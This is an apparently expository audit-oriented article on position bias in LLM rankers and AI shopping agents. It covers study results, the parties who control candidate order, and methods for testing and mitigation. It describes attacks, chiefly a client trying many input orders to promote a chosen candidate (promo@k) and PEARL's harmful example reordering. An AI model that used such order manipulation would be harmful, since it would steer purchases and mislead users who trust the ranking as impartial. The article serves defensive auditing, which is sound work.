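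Five small models failed. Llama 3.2 1B chose the first hotel every time, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 0.6B at least 98% of the time, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B 88.2% of the time. Whoever orders the listings can decide the great majority of these models' bookings. Size doesn't fully explain the failures, because Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B are also small and passed. The larger commercial models, including GPT-5.4, passed too.

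A model can pass and still often change its booking when the order of the hotels changes. Suppose a model picks the first of two hotels 80% of the time, which is a passing score. Each pair for which it picks the same hotel in both orders adds one first-place choice and one second-place choice, which pulls the score towards 50%. To reach 80%, the model must therefore change its booking with the order in at least 60% of the pairs. The highest score among the models that passed was 80.7%.

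A score of 50% can also mislead, because a preference for the first hotel in some pairs can cancel out a preference for the second in others. The gate serves Kireyev's purpose of removing models whose choices barely depend on price or quality, but the share of pairs on which the booking changes is more informative for a security audit.

Averages across models can hide strong position bias in individual models. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that, across all the models it tested, a hotel listed fifth was recommended 3.7 percentage points less often than one listed first. Most of the models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. The average is therefore of little use to a hotel owner whose guests all use the same assistant.

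### Position matters most between similar products

In a logit model, position affects the probability of selection most when the choice is close. With Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection by 3.4. In a choice between two products, that would raise a 50% chance to 77%, but a 1% chance only to about 3%. A better position therefore helps a seller much more when its product is similar to its competitors' than when it is poor.

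*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was concentrated in choices between two options of similar utility. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured the price difference needed to cancel the advantage of the first position. At equal prices, every model chose the first product almost every time. A price difference of 3.2% or less offset this preference in the price-sensitive models. The difference had to be 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, whose choices depended little on price.

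A difference of 3.2% is tiny next to the doubling of price in ACES, probably because only price varied in this comparison, so even a small discount gave the model a clear reason to choose the cheaper product. In ACES, ratings, reviews, tags and the model's preference for particular products also affected the choice. The monetary value of a position depends on what else differs between the products, so a figure from one store shouldn't be applied to another.

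In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the order in which agents viewed two products also strongly affected which one they chose. The agents had the two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to add the better product to their cart. The study covered more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

That finding is about the order in which an agent reads listings, so it doesn't show which position on a results page is best for a seller. But it suggests that the order in which an agent opens listings could affect which product it buys. Thirty people who chose between the same pairs showed an order effect of only 4 points. They used a simple two-option screen rather than browser tabs, so the comparison with the agents is approximate.

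### Whether more reasoning removes the effect

If position bias fades as models think longer, it may be a temporary problem that careful configuration can solve. Wadi and Ma's results support this for the final choice, at least in the models they tested. The evidence on close choices also fits, since a model that compares two products more thoroughly may find a real difference between them and have less need to use position as a tiebreaker.

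Asking a model to write out its reasoning isn't enough to remove position effects. The ACES prompt told agents to explain how each product performed on their criteria, but they still showed strong position effects. Telling them to ignore position did little to reduce these effects. The agents that Cherep and colleagues tested also wrote out their thoughts before every action.

High reasoning effort doesn't guarantee consistency. In a benchmark by LechMazur (2026), models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort was the most order-sensitive model, changing its verdict in 66% of decisive pairs, against 45% for the median model. The same model family passed Kireyev's gate, and GPT-5.4 had the strongest response to price of any model in that study. The two results are compatible, because hotels differ in price, stars and location,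 while two versions of one story may give a model little basis for choosing. The story benchmark doesn't show that reasoning made GPT-5.4 more order-sensitive, because that would require a comparison with the same model at lower effort.

On balance, a product's position still seems to affect whether AI shopping agents choose it, mostly when the alternatives are close. More reasoning effort probably weakens the effect without removing it. Close alternatives are common in online shopping, where a search for toothpaste or phone covers returns many products with similar prices and ratings. An audit would therefore miss most of the bias if it tested only searches where one product is clearly best.

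The test should also use the same reasoning effort that customers will get. More reasoning is slower and more expensive, so an operator might evaluate an agent at a high setting and then deploy it at a lower one. Based on Wadi and Ma's results, the lower setting could produce a position bias that the evaluation didn't find.

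## Who can influence the order, and what placement gains them

Once auditors have found which positions a model favours, they need to establish who can put a candidate in those positions. Usually several parties can, and they differ in how directly they control the order and how much they can learn about the result.

| Party | What it controls | What it can observe | Evidence of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
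| Platform | The ranking formula, badges and the choice of candidates | Every bid, ranking and purchase | A simulation in which a formula plays the buyer |
| Paying advertiser | Its bid and its ad | Often only total views and clicks | None for the model's own ranking |
| Seller who improves its retrieval rank | Its page and product data | Its search rank, and whether the assistant cites it | Experiments with real documents and two older models |
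| Seller who answers first | Its response time | The requests it gets and the sales it makes | A simulated market run by real language models |
| Client who submits the list | The entire order | The ranking that comes back each time | Direct experiments on rankers |

Neither the research nor the companies' own statements document a case of someone deliberately exploiting position bias in a deployed LLM ranker. But some of these parties already compete for good positions for other reasons. A shop that pays a consultant to raise its search engine rank may also move up in an assistant's prompt, without anyone intending it.

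### Sellers who improve their retrieval rank

A page that ranks higher in the first-stage retriever's results usually appears earlier in the prompt too, so sellers can influence input position through search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of trying to improve a page's search rank. A newer practice is to rewrite pages so that language models will prefer them. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) compared the value of the two.

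The benchmark has more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains. For each query, a model received a short list of documents, usually five to ten, and wrote an answer with citations. The tests measured how early the answer cited a particular document. In the rewriting tests, a language model first edited that document in a set style, for example to sound more authoritative or to include statistics. In the placement tests, a randomly chosen document was moved to a given position with its text unchanged.

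The table shows how many places the document's citation gained or lost on average when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. A dash marks a position beyond that domain's average list length.

| Input position | Amazon products | Video games | Books | Web questions | News | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.77 | +1.89 | +1.60 | +0.87 | +0.70 | +1.54 |
| 2 | +1.78 | +1.28 | +1.28 | +0.19 | +0.45 | +0.41 |
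| 3 | +0.67 | +0.57 | +0.48 | −0.22 | −0.01 | −0.37 |
| 4 | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.30 | −0.13 | −0.36 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.53 | −0.21 | −0.53 |
| 8 | −0.76 | −0.58 | −0.59 | – | −0.70 | – |
| 10 | −0.78 | −0.64 | – | – | – | – |

The table shows losses for the last positions because the documents started in random positions. In a list of ten, a document placed tenth started higher nine times out of ten, so placing it there usually moved it down. Zero in this table therefore represents an average starting position.

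The differences between rows are more useful to a seller. Moving an Amazon product from tenth place to first in the search results raises it about 3.5 places in the citations, and moving it from second to first raises it one. Moving it from tenth to eighth gains almost nothing, because nearly all of the benefit is in the top few positions.

Rewriting a candidate's text achieved much less than placing it first. Adding a summary to the top of an Amazon product's description worked best, raising its citation by 0.36 places, about an eighth of the gain from first position. No rewriting method produced a statistically significant gain for web questions, news or debates. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, first position raised a citation by between 0.31 and 1.61 places, and no rewriting method helped significantly in any domain. The gains from rewriting shrank as more sellers used the same method.

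Earlier researchers were more optimistic about rewriting, but they counted how many words of the answer were about a page. Puerto and colleagues argue that this count doesn't measure preference, since a model can describe a page at length and still cite it late.

The comparison makes placement look more useful to sellers than it is, because the researchers could put any document first, while a seller has to outrank every competitor, and only one page per query can do that. Rewriting might also change a page's search rank, which the experiment did not account for.

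Puerto and colleagues also kept the rewriting honest, deliberately excluding hidden instructions and other hostile edits. Manipulative text can affect choices more than order does. In shopping tests, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that popularity claims, such as a product having sold more than 50,000 units, lowered every model's accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Changing positions moved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points, although GPT-4o lost eight in one task. Gemini was right more than 90% of the time, so few of its choices can have been close, and position affects close choices most.

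A seller can track its progress by asking the assistant the questions its customers ask and recording where its page appears in the answers. The seller normally can't see the prompt, so it can't tell whether a gain came from a better position in the prompt or from better text. This makes position harder to exploit deliberately, but the seller can still repeat whatever raised its sales without knowing why it worked.

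### Sellers who answer first

Some agents write to several businesses and wait for offers instead of choosing from a finished list, so the order also depends on how quickly each business replies.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might search for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has parking, then message some of the restaurants it finds. The restaurants' agents reply with proposals that list items and prices, and the customer's agent pays for one. The researchers also ran the market with building contractors instead of restaurants.

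One experiment tested the order of the search results separately from the order in which proposals arrived. When three identical businesses appeared in the results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the business in third place 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors, compared with 33% for an unbiased agent.

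Arrival order had a far larger effect. The agents accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the first proposal's advantage at 10 to 30 times, but the smallest was only 4.5 times. In that case, GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions.

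The two orders have such different effects because a search list reaches the agent all at once, while proposals arrive one by one. An agent that pays for the first proposal may never see the second, whereas an agent that prefers the top of a list could still have read the rest. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were settling for the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers.

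If the agent pays before the competing proposals reach its prompt, shuffling the prompt can't correct the problem. The operator would have to hold the proposals until a deadline and then show them to the agent together, in random order. Auditors can distinguish this problem from ordinary position bias by logging how many proposals the agent had received when it paid. If it had all three and still took the first, it has ordinary position bias.

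Accepting the first offer hurts customers only when a later offer would have been better. In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 and measured the total benefit to customers, defined as the value of what they wanted minus what they paid. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that with longer lists the agents contacted less suitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. They didn't separate this explanation from others, such as the longer list confusing the agent.

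A fast seller doesn't need to know anything about language models or its competitors to discover that quick replies bring in more sales. It can learn this from the requests it receives and the payments that follow. The simulation doesn't show how long this advantage would last, because the simulated businesses couldn't adapt. In a real market, slower sellers would presumably speed up.

### Platforms that set the ranking formula

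A platform can change the ranking directly, and it sees every resulting purchase. If sellers pay it for prominence, it may have a reason to rank worse products higher. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which the platform and the sellers, without communicating, each learn by trial and error what earns them the most.

The market has six sellers, whose products range in quality from 0.90 down to 0.20. Better products cost more to make and have higher prices. In each round, every seller chooses a bid between 0 and 2 and decides how aggressively to write its product description. The platform chooses how much weight $w$ to give to bids, and ranks the products by this score:

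$$\text{score}_i = (1-w)\,q_i + w\,\frac{b_i}{2}$$

Here $q_i$ is the product's quality and $b_i$ is the seller's bid. The ranking depends only on quality when $w$ is 0 and only on bids when $w$ is 1. The platform can also award badges such as "Top Pick" and add a decoy, an option that makes another product look better by comparison.

The buyer then calculates a utility for each product from its quality, its price $p_i$ and a sum of biases $B_i$:

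$$U_i = 0.15\,q_i - 0.30\,p_i + B_i$$

Any of the top three positions adds 0.90 to $B_i$, and first place adds another 0.40. Last place adds 0.15 and a badge adds 1.20. Aggressive descriptions and decoys also increase $B_i$. The buyer chooses at random, with higher-utility products more likely to be picked, following the logit rule that Allouah and colleagues used to analyse real shopping agents.

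Affonso ran the market for 20,000 rounds, repeated the run 100 times, and measured consumer surplus, which is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the platform ranks by quality and descriptions are plain | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

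Sellers acting alone did no harm, because the platform was still ranking by quality. The best products held the positions where persuasive descriptions work best, and their sellers earned more per sale, so those sellers had more to gain from good descriptions. When the platform gave weight to bids, sellers of weaker products could buy those positions, and the worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

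Affonso also switched the biases on and off in every combination. Consumers lost 29.4% with position bias alone and 22.1% with badges alone. These effects overlap, so they can't be treated as shares of a total. The paper's conclusion that removing position bias would eliminate nearly 80% of the harm therefore doesn't follow from 29.4 being 79% of 37.1.

The main limitation is that the buyer is a formula calibrated to data from language models, not an actual language model. In the paper, the best product's quality and price give it only about 0.05 more utility than the worst, while first place adds 1.30. Quality therefore hardly affects the buyer's choices, and the buyer depends on the platform to put good products first.

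By the same formula, a buyer with no biases would choose almost at random and get an average surplus of about 0.14, which is less than consumers got when the platform and sellers were both exploiting the biases. In the fair market, position bias helps consumers because it draws the buyer to the product that the platform has ranked first for quality. The 37.1% therefore measures what consumers lose when the platform stops ranking by quality and the buyer still favors the top-ranked product, not how much worse off they are than with a careful buyer.

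The calibration also overstates position bias for some models. Affonso based it on ACES, which found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top row 77% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash would do so only about 58% of the time, according to the coefficients from that study. A real model can also notice when the top product is clearly worse.

The platform's incentives are simplified too. It earns money only from the winning seller's bid, takes no commission on sales and never loses a dissatisfied customer. This makes the result for the platform alone hard to interpret, because sellers bid nothing in that condition. Under the paper's payoff formula, every ranking earned the platform zero, so it had no feedback to learn from. The 27.0% loss may come from arbitrary choices rather than learned exploitation.

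When Affonso fixed the weight on bids, sellers' learning benefited consumers at every tested weight up to 0.67 but left them 69.2% worse off at a weight of 1. This is likely because quality still decides between equal bids at any weight below 1. Real platforms may not have such a sharp threshold, but the result gives auditors good reason to ask for the ranking formula, including how much relevance or quality counts once sellers have paid.

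### What commercial assistants say about placement

Companies already sell placement next to AI answers. Paying for placement can exploit position bias in an LLM ranker only if it changes what the model reads, not just what the user sees.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for users of its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below the answer, and the company decides which to show first based on factors including relevance and bids. OpenAI states that ads run on separate systems and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the answers. ChatGPT can't see the ads unless the user shares one, and advertisers receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. On this account, advertisers buy a position on the user's screen, where the model's position bias has no effect.

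The money involved is a reason to test that separation. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that ChatGPT ads had tens of thousands of advertisers and annualised revenue of $1 billion. According to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*, the company has also tested a format that shows several advertisers together and is sold by auction, with the highest bidder paying a price set by the next bid.

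Users of the Free plan can turn ads off in return for lower usage limits, so an outside auditor could ask the same shopping questions with ads on and off. The auditor would need to repeat each question several times, because answers vary even with the same ad setting. If the recommendations didn't differ between the two settings, that would suggest the displayed ads have no influence, but it wouldn't rule out other commercial influences.

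OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says that ChatGPT selects its ordinary product results by their relevance to the request, using product data, other third-party content and the answers the model generates before it searches. OpenAI has published two versions of this page. Both say that product results are not ads, but only one adds that they are not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". An auditor who relies on such a statement should keep a dated copy.

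The page also lists factors ChatGPT uses to order the merchants selling a given product, including availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. The initial answer typically shows the first merchant's price, which may not be the lowest, so merchants have an incentive to be listed first.

ChatGPT used to take its order of merchants from outside sources. Search Engine Land reported in 2025 that it listed merchants mainly in the order that third-party data providers supplied, and did not re-rank them by price, shipping or return policy. A merchant who rose in a provider's ranking would have risen in ChatGPT's list too. An operator can inherit an order this way without choosing it, so an audit should trace the order back to the company that first produced it.

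Merchants can now apply to send their product data directly to OpenAI in a feed. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that ChatGPT was taking more of its product picks from sources connected through such feeds. A feed may therefore help a product become a candidate, but this isn't evidence that it gives the product a better input position. OpenAI's shopping page doesn't explain the order in which candidates reach the model.

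In February 2026, Google introduced a shopping ad format for AI Mode, its conversational search (PPC Land, 2026). The format shows retailers' products, labelled as sponsored, alongside unpaid recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Google tests a new way to turn engagement into sales for brands*.

In another programme, Direct Offers, brands present deals to people shopping in Google's AI search. Google announced in May that brands would soon be able to supply eligible products and set limits, which its Gemini model would use to build an offer that suits the search. In this case the model does read the advertiser's material. That doesn't mean payment affects the unpaid recommendations, but an auditor should find out whether the sponsored products are in the model's prompt when it writes those recommendations, and at what position.

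### Clients who submit the list

A client that sends its own candidates to a ranking service, such as a company that sells flea treatments, writes the list and so controls its order. It doesn't have to outrank anyone in a search engine, reply faster or pay for a place.

The developer of an AI agent has similar control over the order of the agent's tool list. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites evidence that agents choosing between tools with the same function favour certain providers and certain positions in the context. A developer who offers one of those tools could get the agent to use it more often by changing its position in the list.

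Auditors can easily overlook clients because they are the service's own customers, and a request with the candidates in an unusual order looks like any other request. Clients also get the best feedback of any party, because they know which order they sent and see the resulting ranking within seconds, for the price of one call. A seller has to infer its position from citations or sales.

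## Testing whether reordering alone can promote a chosen candidate

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a client could gain by trying several orders of the same list. Their simulated attacker picks one candidate the user has shown no interest in, submits the list in up to 50 random orders, and keeps the order that ranks the target highest. In the most exposed of 24 model-dataset combinations, 57% of targets normally ranked outside the top five but reached it in at least one order.

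### The attacker and its target

The attacker controls only the order of the candidates and sees only the resulting rankings. Its attack budget is the number of orders it may try.

Each list held 25 candidates from Amazon Books, Amazon Fashion or MovieLens, a public collection of movie ratings. Some were items the user later rated, and the rest came from a conventional recommender or, if the list was still too short, from the catalogue. The target was always an item the user didn't later rate. The user might still have liked it, so a promoted target isn't necessarily a bad recommendation.

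Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models that they had fine-tuned to rank, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they used 300 lists with one target each. They scored candidates by the model's token probabilities, so random sampling could not affect the result.

### Mean rank, adversarial rank and promo@k

The paper counts ranks from 0, so the top five places are ranks 0 to 4. Suppose the attacker tries five orders and the ranker places the target at ranks 9, 7, 4, 8 and 7. The target's mean rank is 7, but its best rank, called the adversarial rank, is 4, so the attack has promoted it into the top five.

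In general, for target $i$ and a budget of $R$ orders:

$$\bar{r}_i = \frac{1}{R_{\max}} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi_{R_{\max}}} r_{i,\pi} \qquad\qquad r_i^{\text{adv}} = \min_{\pi \in \Pi_R} r_{i,\pi}$$

$$\text{promo@}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\bar{r}_i \ge k > r_i^{\text{adv}}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,\pi}$ is the target's rank when the input order is $\pi$, $\Pi_R$ is the set of orders the attacker tries, and $N$ is the number of targets. The bracket equals 1 when the mean rank is outside the top $k$ and the adversarial rank is inside it. The mean covers all $R_{\max} = 50$ orders even when the attacker's budget is smaller, so a larger budget cannot lower promo@k.

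Because the definition uses the mean rank, it also counts some targets that barely need an attack. A target with ranks 4, 4, 4, 4 and 14 has a mean of 6, so it counts as promoted although it reached the top five in four of the five orders. An auditor can identify such cases by also reporting how often each promoted target reaches the top $k$.

### What fifty orders achieved

With Llama-3.2-3B on MovieLens, reordering moved 36 of the 300 targets into the top five, a promo@5 of 0.12. Another 46 had a mean rank in the top five without any attack, and the remaining 218 never reached it. On average, a target's best rank was 3.34 places better than its mean rank.

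Promo@5 was 0.023 when the attacker tried one order, 0.067 with five, 0.090 with ten, 0.103 with twenty and 0.120 with fifty. The single-order figure reflects luck alone, since an attacker with one try cannot choose between orders. Ten orders achieved three quarters of the Promo@5 reached with fifty, so limiting clients to a few requests per list would reduce this kind of manipulation but not eliminate it.

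The curve also suggests that most targets had almost no chance of promotion, while a few were promoted often. If every target had the same 2.3% chance in each order, and the tries were independent, 50 orders would have promoted 69% of them, but only 12% were promoted. Those targets probably reached the top five in roughly one order in five, although this estimate rests on only seven successes at a budget of one.

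Zhang and colleagues also found that moving the target to a favourable position raised it by 1.86 places in the ranking on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description raised it by 0.33. Adding a genre is a very simple edit, so the comparison doesn't show that position has more effect than a carefully written description.

### Results by model size and dataset

The table gives promo@5 for each model at a budget of 50 orders.

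| Model | MovieLens | Amazon Books | Amazon Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.100 | 0.427 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.100 | 0.497 | 0.387 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.097 | 0.570 | 0.317 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.140 | 0.477 | 0.273 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.120 | 0.480 | 0.297 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.113 | 0.497 | 0.270 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.147 | 0.540 | 0.267 |

Promo@5 doesn't fall steadily with model size in any column. The small differences mean little, because a result of 0.12 from 300 targets has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, and retraining the same model on MovieLens changed the result by at least as much as switching models did.

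Results varied far more by dataset than by model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that position has more influence when the model has less information to use, as in the two Amazon datasets, where item descriptions and user histories are sparser. They present this as an association, and it can't be the whole explanation, because Books was easier to exploit than Fashion even though the models ranked Books more accurately.

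The contents of the lists may also contribute. If a list contains only two items that the user later rated, at least three of the top five places must go to other items, however the ranker orders them. Promoting a target may then just replace one unwanted item with another, which matters a great deal to the sellers of those items but very little to the user.

### Kendall's tau as a warning sign

A full attack test takes 50 calls per list, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a measure that needed fewer. For each of the 24 combinations, they compared promo@5 with Kendall's tau, the average agreement between rankings of shuffled copies of the same list. The relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of −0.974, and less stable rankers were easier to exploit.

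Much of this correlation comes from the gaps between datasets. For Llama-3.2-3B, tau was 0.85 on MovieLens, 0.66 on Fashion and 0.56 on Books, while promo@5 rose from 0.12 to 0.30 to 0.48. Three well-separated clusters like these can produce a high correlation even if tau and promo@5 are unrelated across the models within each cluster.

After controlling for dataset, the correlation was −0.776, so tau does help distinguish between models. But each dataset has only eight models. The correlation was −0.857 within Books, −0.812 within Fashion and −0.541 within MovieLens. The MovieLens result is inconclusive (p = 0.17) because the eight promo@5 scores there were too close together to show much of a pattern.

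Tau and promo@5 were likely to be related, because both describe how far candidates move when someone shuffles the input. An auditor who has saved the rankings from 50 shuffles can calculate either one, and can treat every low-relevance candidate as a target without calling the model again. Tau saves money only because it needs fewer shuffles. Two orders per list are enough to estimate a rough average tau over many lists.

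Tau is much less useful for identifying which individual lists are vulnerable. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) had two 7-billion-parameter models rank lists of 20 items. Du measured how much the rankings from two input orders disagreed, then checked whether this predicted disagreement among four orders of the same list. The correlation was between 0.56 and 0.70 when those four included the original two, but between −0.11 and 0.24 when all four were new.

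Du's result is consistent with the correlation across 24 settings, because an average over many lists can be reliable even when the figure for each list is not. But it means that an operator shouldn't shuffle each incoming list twice and protect only those that look unstable.

A good quality score can't replace either measure. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) compared five fine-tuned models whose quality scores for ranking passages were almost identical. When they reordered the input, the sets of passages that passed a fixed score threshold overlapped by 84% for the most stable model and 66% for the least stable. They also warn that tau measures movement in the ranking and is no substitute for measuring the outcome that matters. For an auditor concerned about manipulation, that outcome is whether reordering promotes the chosen candidate.

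### How much of the gain is luck

Keeping the best of many tries raises the score of any ranker whose output varies, whatever the cause. A ranker that ignored its input and returned 25 candidates in random order would have no position bias, but a given target would have a 20% chance of landing in the top five on each try. Over 50 tries, it would almost certainly land there at least once, so Promo@5 would be close to 1.

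Zhang and colleagues used a scoring method that involved no sampling, so sampling randomness can't explain the promotions in their experiments. As a control, they ran the same attack on a permutation-invariant ranker, and promo@5 was 0 on MovieLens and Books and 0.003 on Fashion. The promotions therefore came from the order of the input.

When a service samples its answers, chance can account for much of the variation. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model 30 times whether a relevant document in a batch of ten was relevant. The variance of its answers was 0.062 when the batch stayed the same and 0.103 when they shuffled it, so about 60% of the variance in the shuffled condition would have appeared without shuffling.

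An auditor can check whether the order or luck promoted the target by resending the winning order several times. If the target stays in the top five, the order works, but if it drops back, the attacker was lucky. A client could still benefit from luck by resending one request until it gets the ranking it wants, but that is a different weakness that removing position bias wouldn't fix.

An order that works for one list may also fail for the next. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, studied models that choose from a fixed set of options. Correcting one model's general preference for certain positions hardly reduced its sensitivity to order, which suggests that most of that sensitivity was specific to each question. But they had trained the model on data with the right answers spread evenly over the positions, so it may have had little general preference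 to correct.

The movie recommender did have favourable positions, so an attacker could gain something by always putting the chosen candidate in one of them. For the larger gains, the attacker would probably have to search for a new order for each user and list.

### Whether the result applies to commercial systems

All eight rankers were fairly small, and the researchers had tuned them. It is unclear whether tuning made them easier or harder to exploit. On lists of 25 movies, the tuned Llama-3.2-3B was more stable than the untuned version that Bito and colleagues tested, with a tau of 0.85 compared with 0.64. On books it was less stable, at 0.56 compared with 0.70. The two teams also built their lists and calculated their scores differently.

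Commercial systems are sensitive to order too. In *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, Lyu and Xia (2026) tested Jev and OpenAI Decisions, two hosted services that return a probability for each option. They gave each service lists of 20 movies and TV shows in three orders. Switching from one order to another moved the item the user later chose into or out of the top ten in 26.8% of cases for Jev and 34.9% for OpenAI Decisions, compared with 50% expected from random rankings. Rankings stayed stable when they repeated the same order, so noise doesn't explain the changes.

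*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-6 Luna, the model that Lyu and Xia used with OpenAI Decisions. The model gave identical answers when the researchers resent a request, but shuffling the options changed 13.2% of them.

A model can be very sensitive to order when there are many options. Liu, Go and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on sorting customer requests into 151 categories. It was right 85.6% of the time on average, but it was right in every order they tried for only 37.8% of requests. With four categories, the gap between those two measures was 2.1 percentage points. The gap is larger with 151 categories partly because they tried as many orders as there were options, and 151 tries offer more chances to find a failure than four.

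Their results give more reason than those of Zhang and colleagues to think that larger models are less affected by order. The largest open model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, had a gap of 2.6 points with 151 categories, compared with 11.1 points for a model with 2.2 billion. The two models were also trained differently, so size may not be the only reason.

These tests show that order affects the results of current commercial services, which is a precondition for the attack. None of them involved trying to promote a chosen candidate, so they don't give promo@k for those services.

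### Who would benefit

A shop that submits its own products and displays the results has little reason to attack the ranker, because it can ignore the ranking and put any product first.

The attack makes sense when someone else relies on the ranking. A comparison site might advertise that an independent AI model ranks its offers, while a commission gives the site a reason to favor one of them. A purchasing consultant with a private interest in one bid might submit suppliers' bids to a client's ranking tool. In both cases the ranking looks impartial, and anyone who checked the service's logs would find that the model did produce it.

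Sellers who can only improve their search rank or respond faster can't try 50 orders of the same list, so a promo@5 measured at a budget of 50 overstates their opportunity. For these sellers, the auditor should measure how much the target gains from the few positions it could realistically reach.

### What a better search could find

Fifty random orders of 25 candidates have a 13% chance of never putting the target in its best position. An attacker who knows which positions the model favours could keep the target there and vary only the other candidates. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound.

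Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) show in *PEARL* how effective a smarter search can be in a related attack. They reordered the worked examples in prompts for Llama-3-8B, using two to six examples so that they could test every order. An attack succeeded if it cut answer quality to half its average or less. Testing every order succeeded on more than 50% of samples in one task and more than 80% in the other. A small neural network trained to propose harmful orders came close to those rates without testing them all.

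Training that network required access to the model's loss, a measure of its error that a ranking service wouldn't normally reveal. An attacker might train the network on an open model and try the resulting orders on the target service, but Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't test whether they would work there.

### Setting the budget and the pass mark

The attack budget should reflect what a real client could do. If a service allows 200 requests an hour and a list stays useful for an hour, a budget of 50 requests is too low. A list for a popular product search may stay the same for weeks, so finding one successful order could be worth thousands of requests. A personalised list that changes at every visit gives the attacker much less time.

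The auditor should report promo@k at several budgets and keep adding orders if the curve is still rising, because a small sample can miss orders that change the result. In a study by Liu, Go and colleagues, one model answered 65.3% of questions correctly in all of four balanced orders, but only 61.0% in all 24 possible orders. Each option appeared once in every position across the four orders. The same design for 25 candidates needs 25 orders and puts the target in every position once. The rest of the budget can then be used for random orders and a search around the best positions.

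The value of $k$ should match the number of results that people see, or be 1 for an agent that buys a single product. The targets should include candidates that normally rank just outside the top $k$, because a real attacker would choose a product with a good chance of success. A random sample of poor candidates would make the system look safer than it is.

Zhang and colleagues don't propose a pass mark. Where outside clients control the order and other people rely on the ranking, a reasonable rule is to require 95% confidence that promo@k is below 2%, counting only promotions that recur when the winning order is run again. With 300 lists, this allows at most one promotion. The standard is achievable, since the permutation-invariant ranker would have passed on all three datasets, with one promotion on Fashion and none elsewhere, although it gave up some ranking quality. The eight ordinary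 rankers each had between 29 and 44 promotions on MovieLens alone.

If no outside party can influence the order, the operator can accept a higher figure. After a system passes, the operator can monitor it with tau, which takes little compute. The operator can shuffle a fixed set of lists a few times after each model update and repeat the full attack test if tau has fallen.

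## Shuffling the list several times and merging the rankings

An operator whose ranker fails the attack test may be able to keep it by having it rank several shuffled copies of the list and merging the results, so that no candidate's final rank depends on a single input position. Tang and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 as permutation self-consistency. It works with any model, including a commercial one that the operator can't modify, but each extra shuffle requires another model call. Whether it also stops manipulation depends on who shuffles the list and what a client can gain by asking again.

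### From shuffled prompts to one ranking

Suppose the flea query has only three candidate passages, A, B and C. The operator's software does the following:

1. It shuffles the passages, say into the order C, A, B, and numbers them 1 to 3.
2. It sends them to the ranker with the usual query and instruction.
3. It translates the numbers in the reply back into passages, so that "[2] > [3] > [1]" becomes ABC.
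4. It repeats these steps with new shuffles and merges the rankings.

It's worth testing the translation in step 3 separately. Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, gave GPT-4o lists of 30 legal passages. Its nDCG@10 was 0.462 with the passages in the retriever's order and 0.139 after a shuffle, compared with 0.372 for the retriever alone. Merging 15 shuffled rankings left the score at 0.139. They found that the models often returned the same position numbers regardless of which passages were in those positions, and merging can't help if the rankings contain no information about the passages.

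Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro fell to almost the same scores. Software that failed to translate the numbers back after shuffling would produce a similar collapse, so operators should check that step before blaming the model.

### Merging by Kemeny, Borda or reciprocal rank

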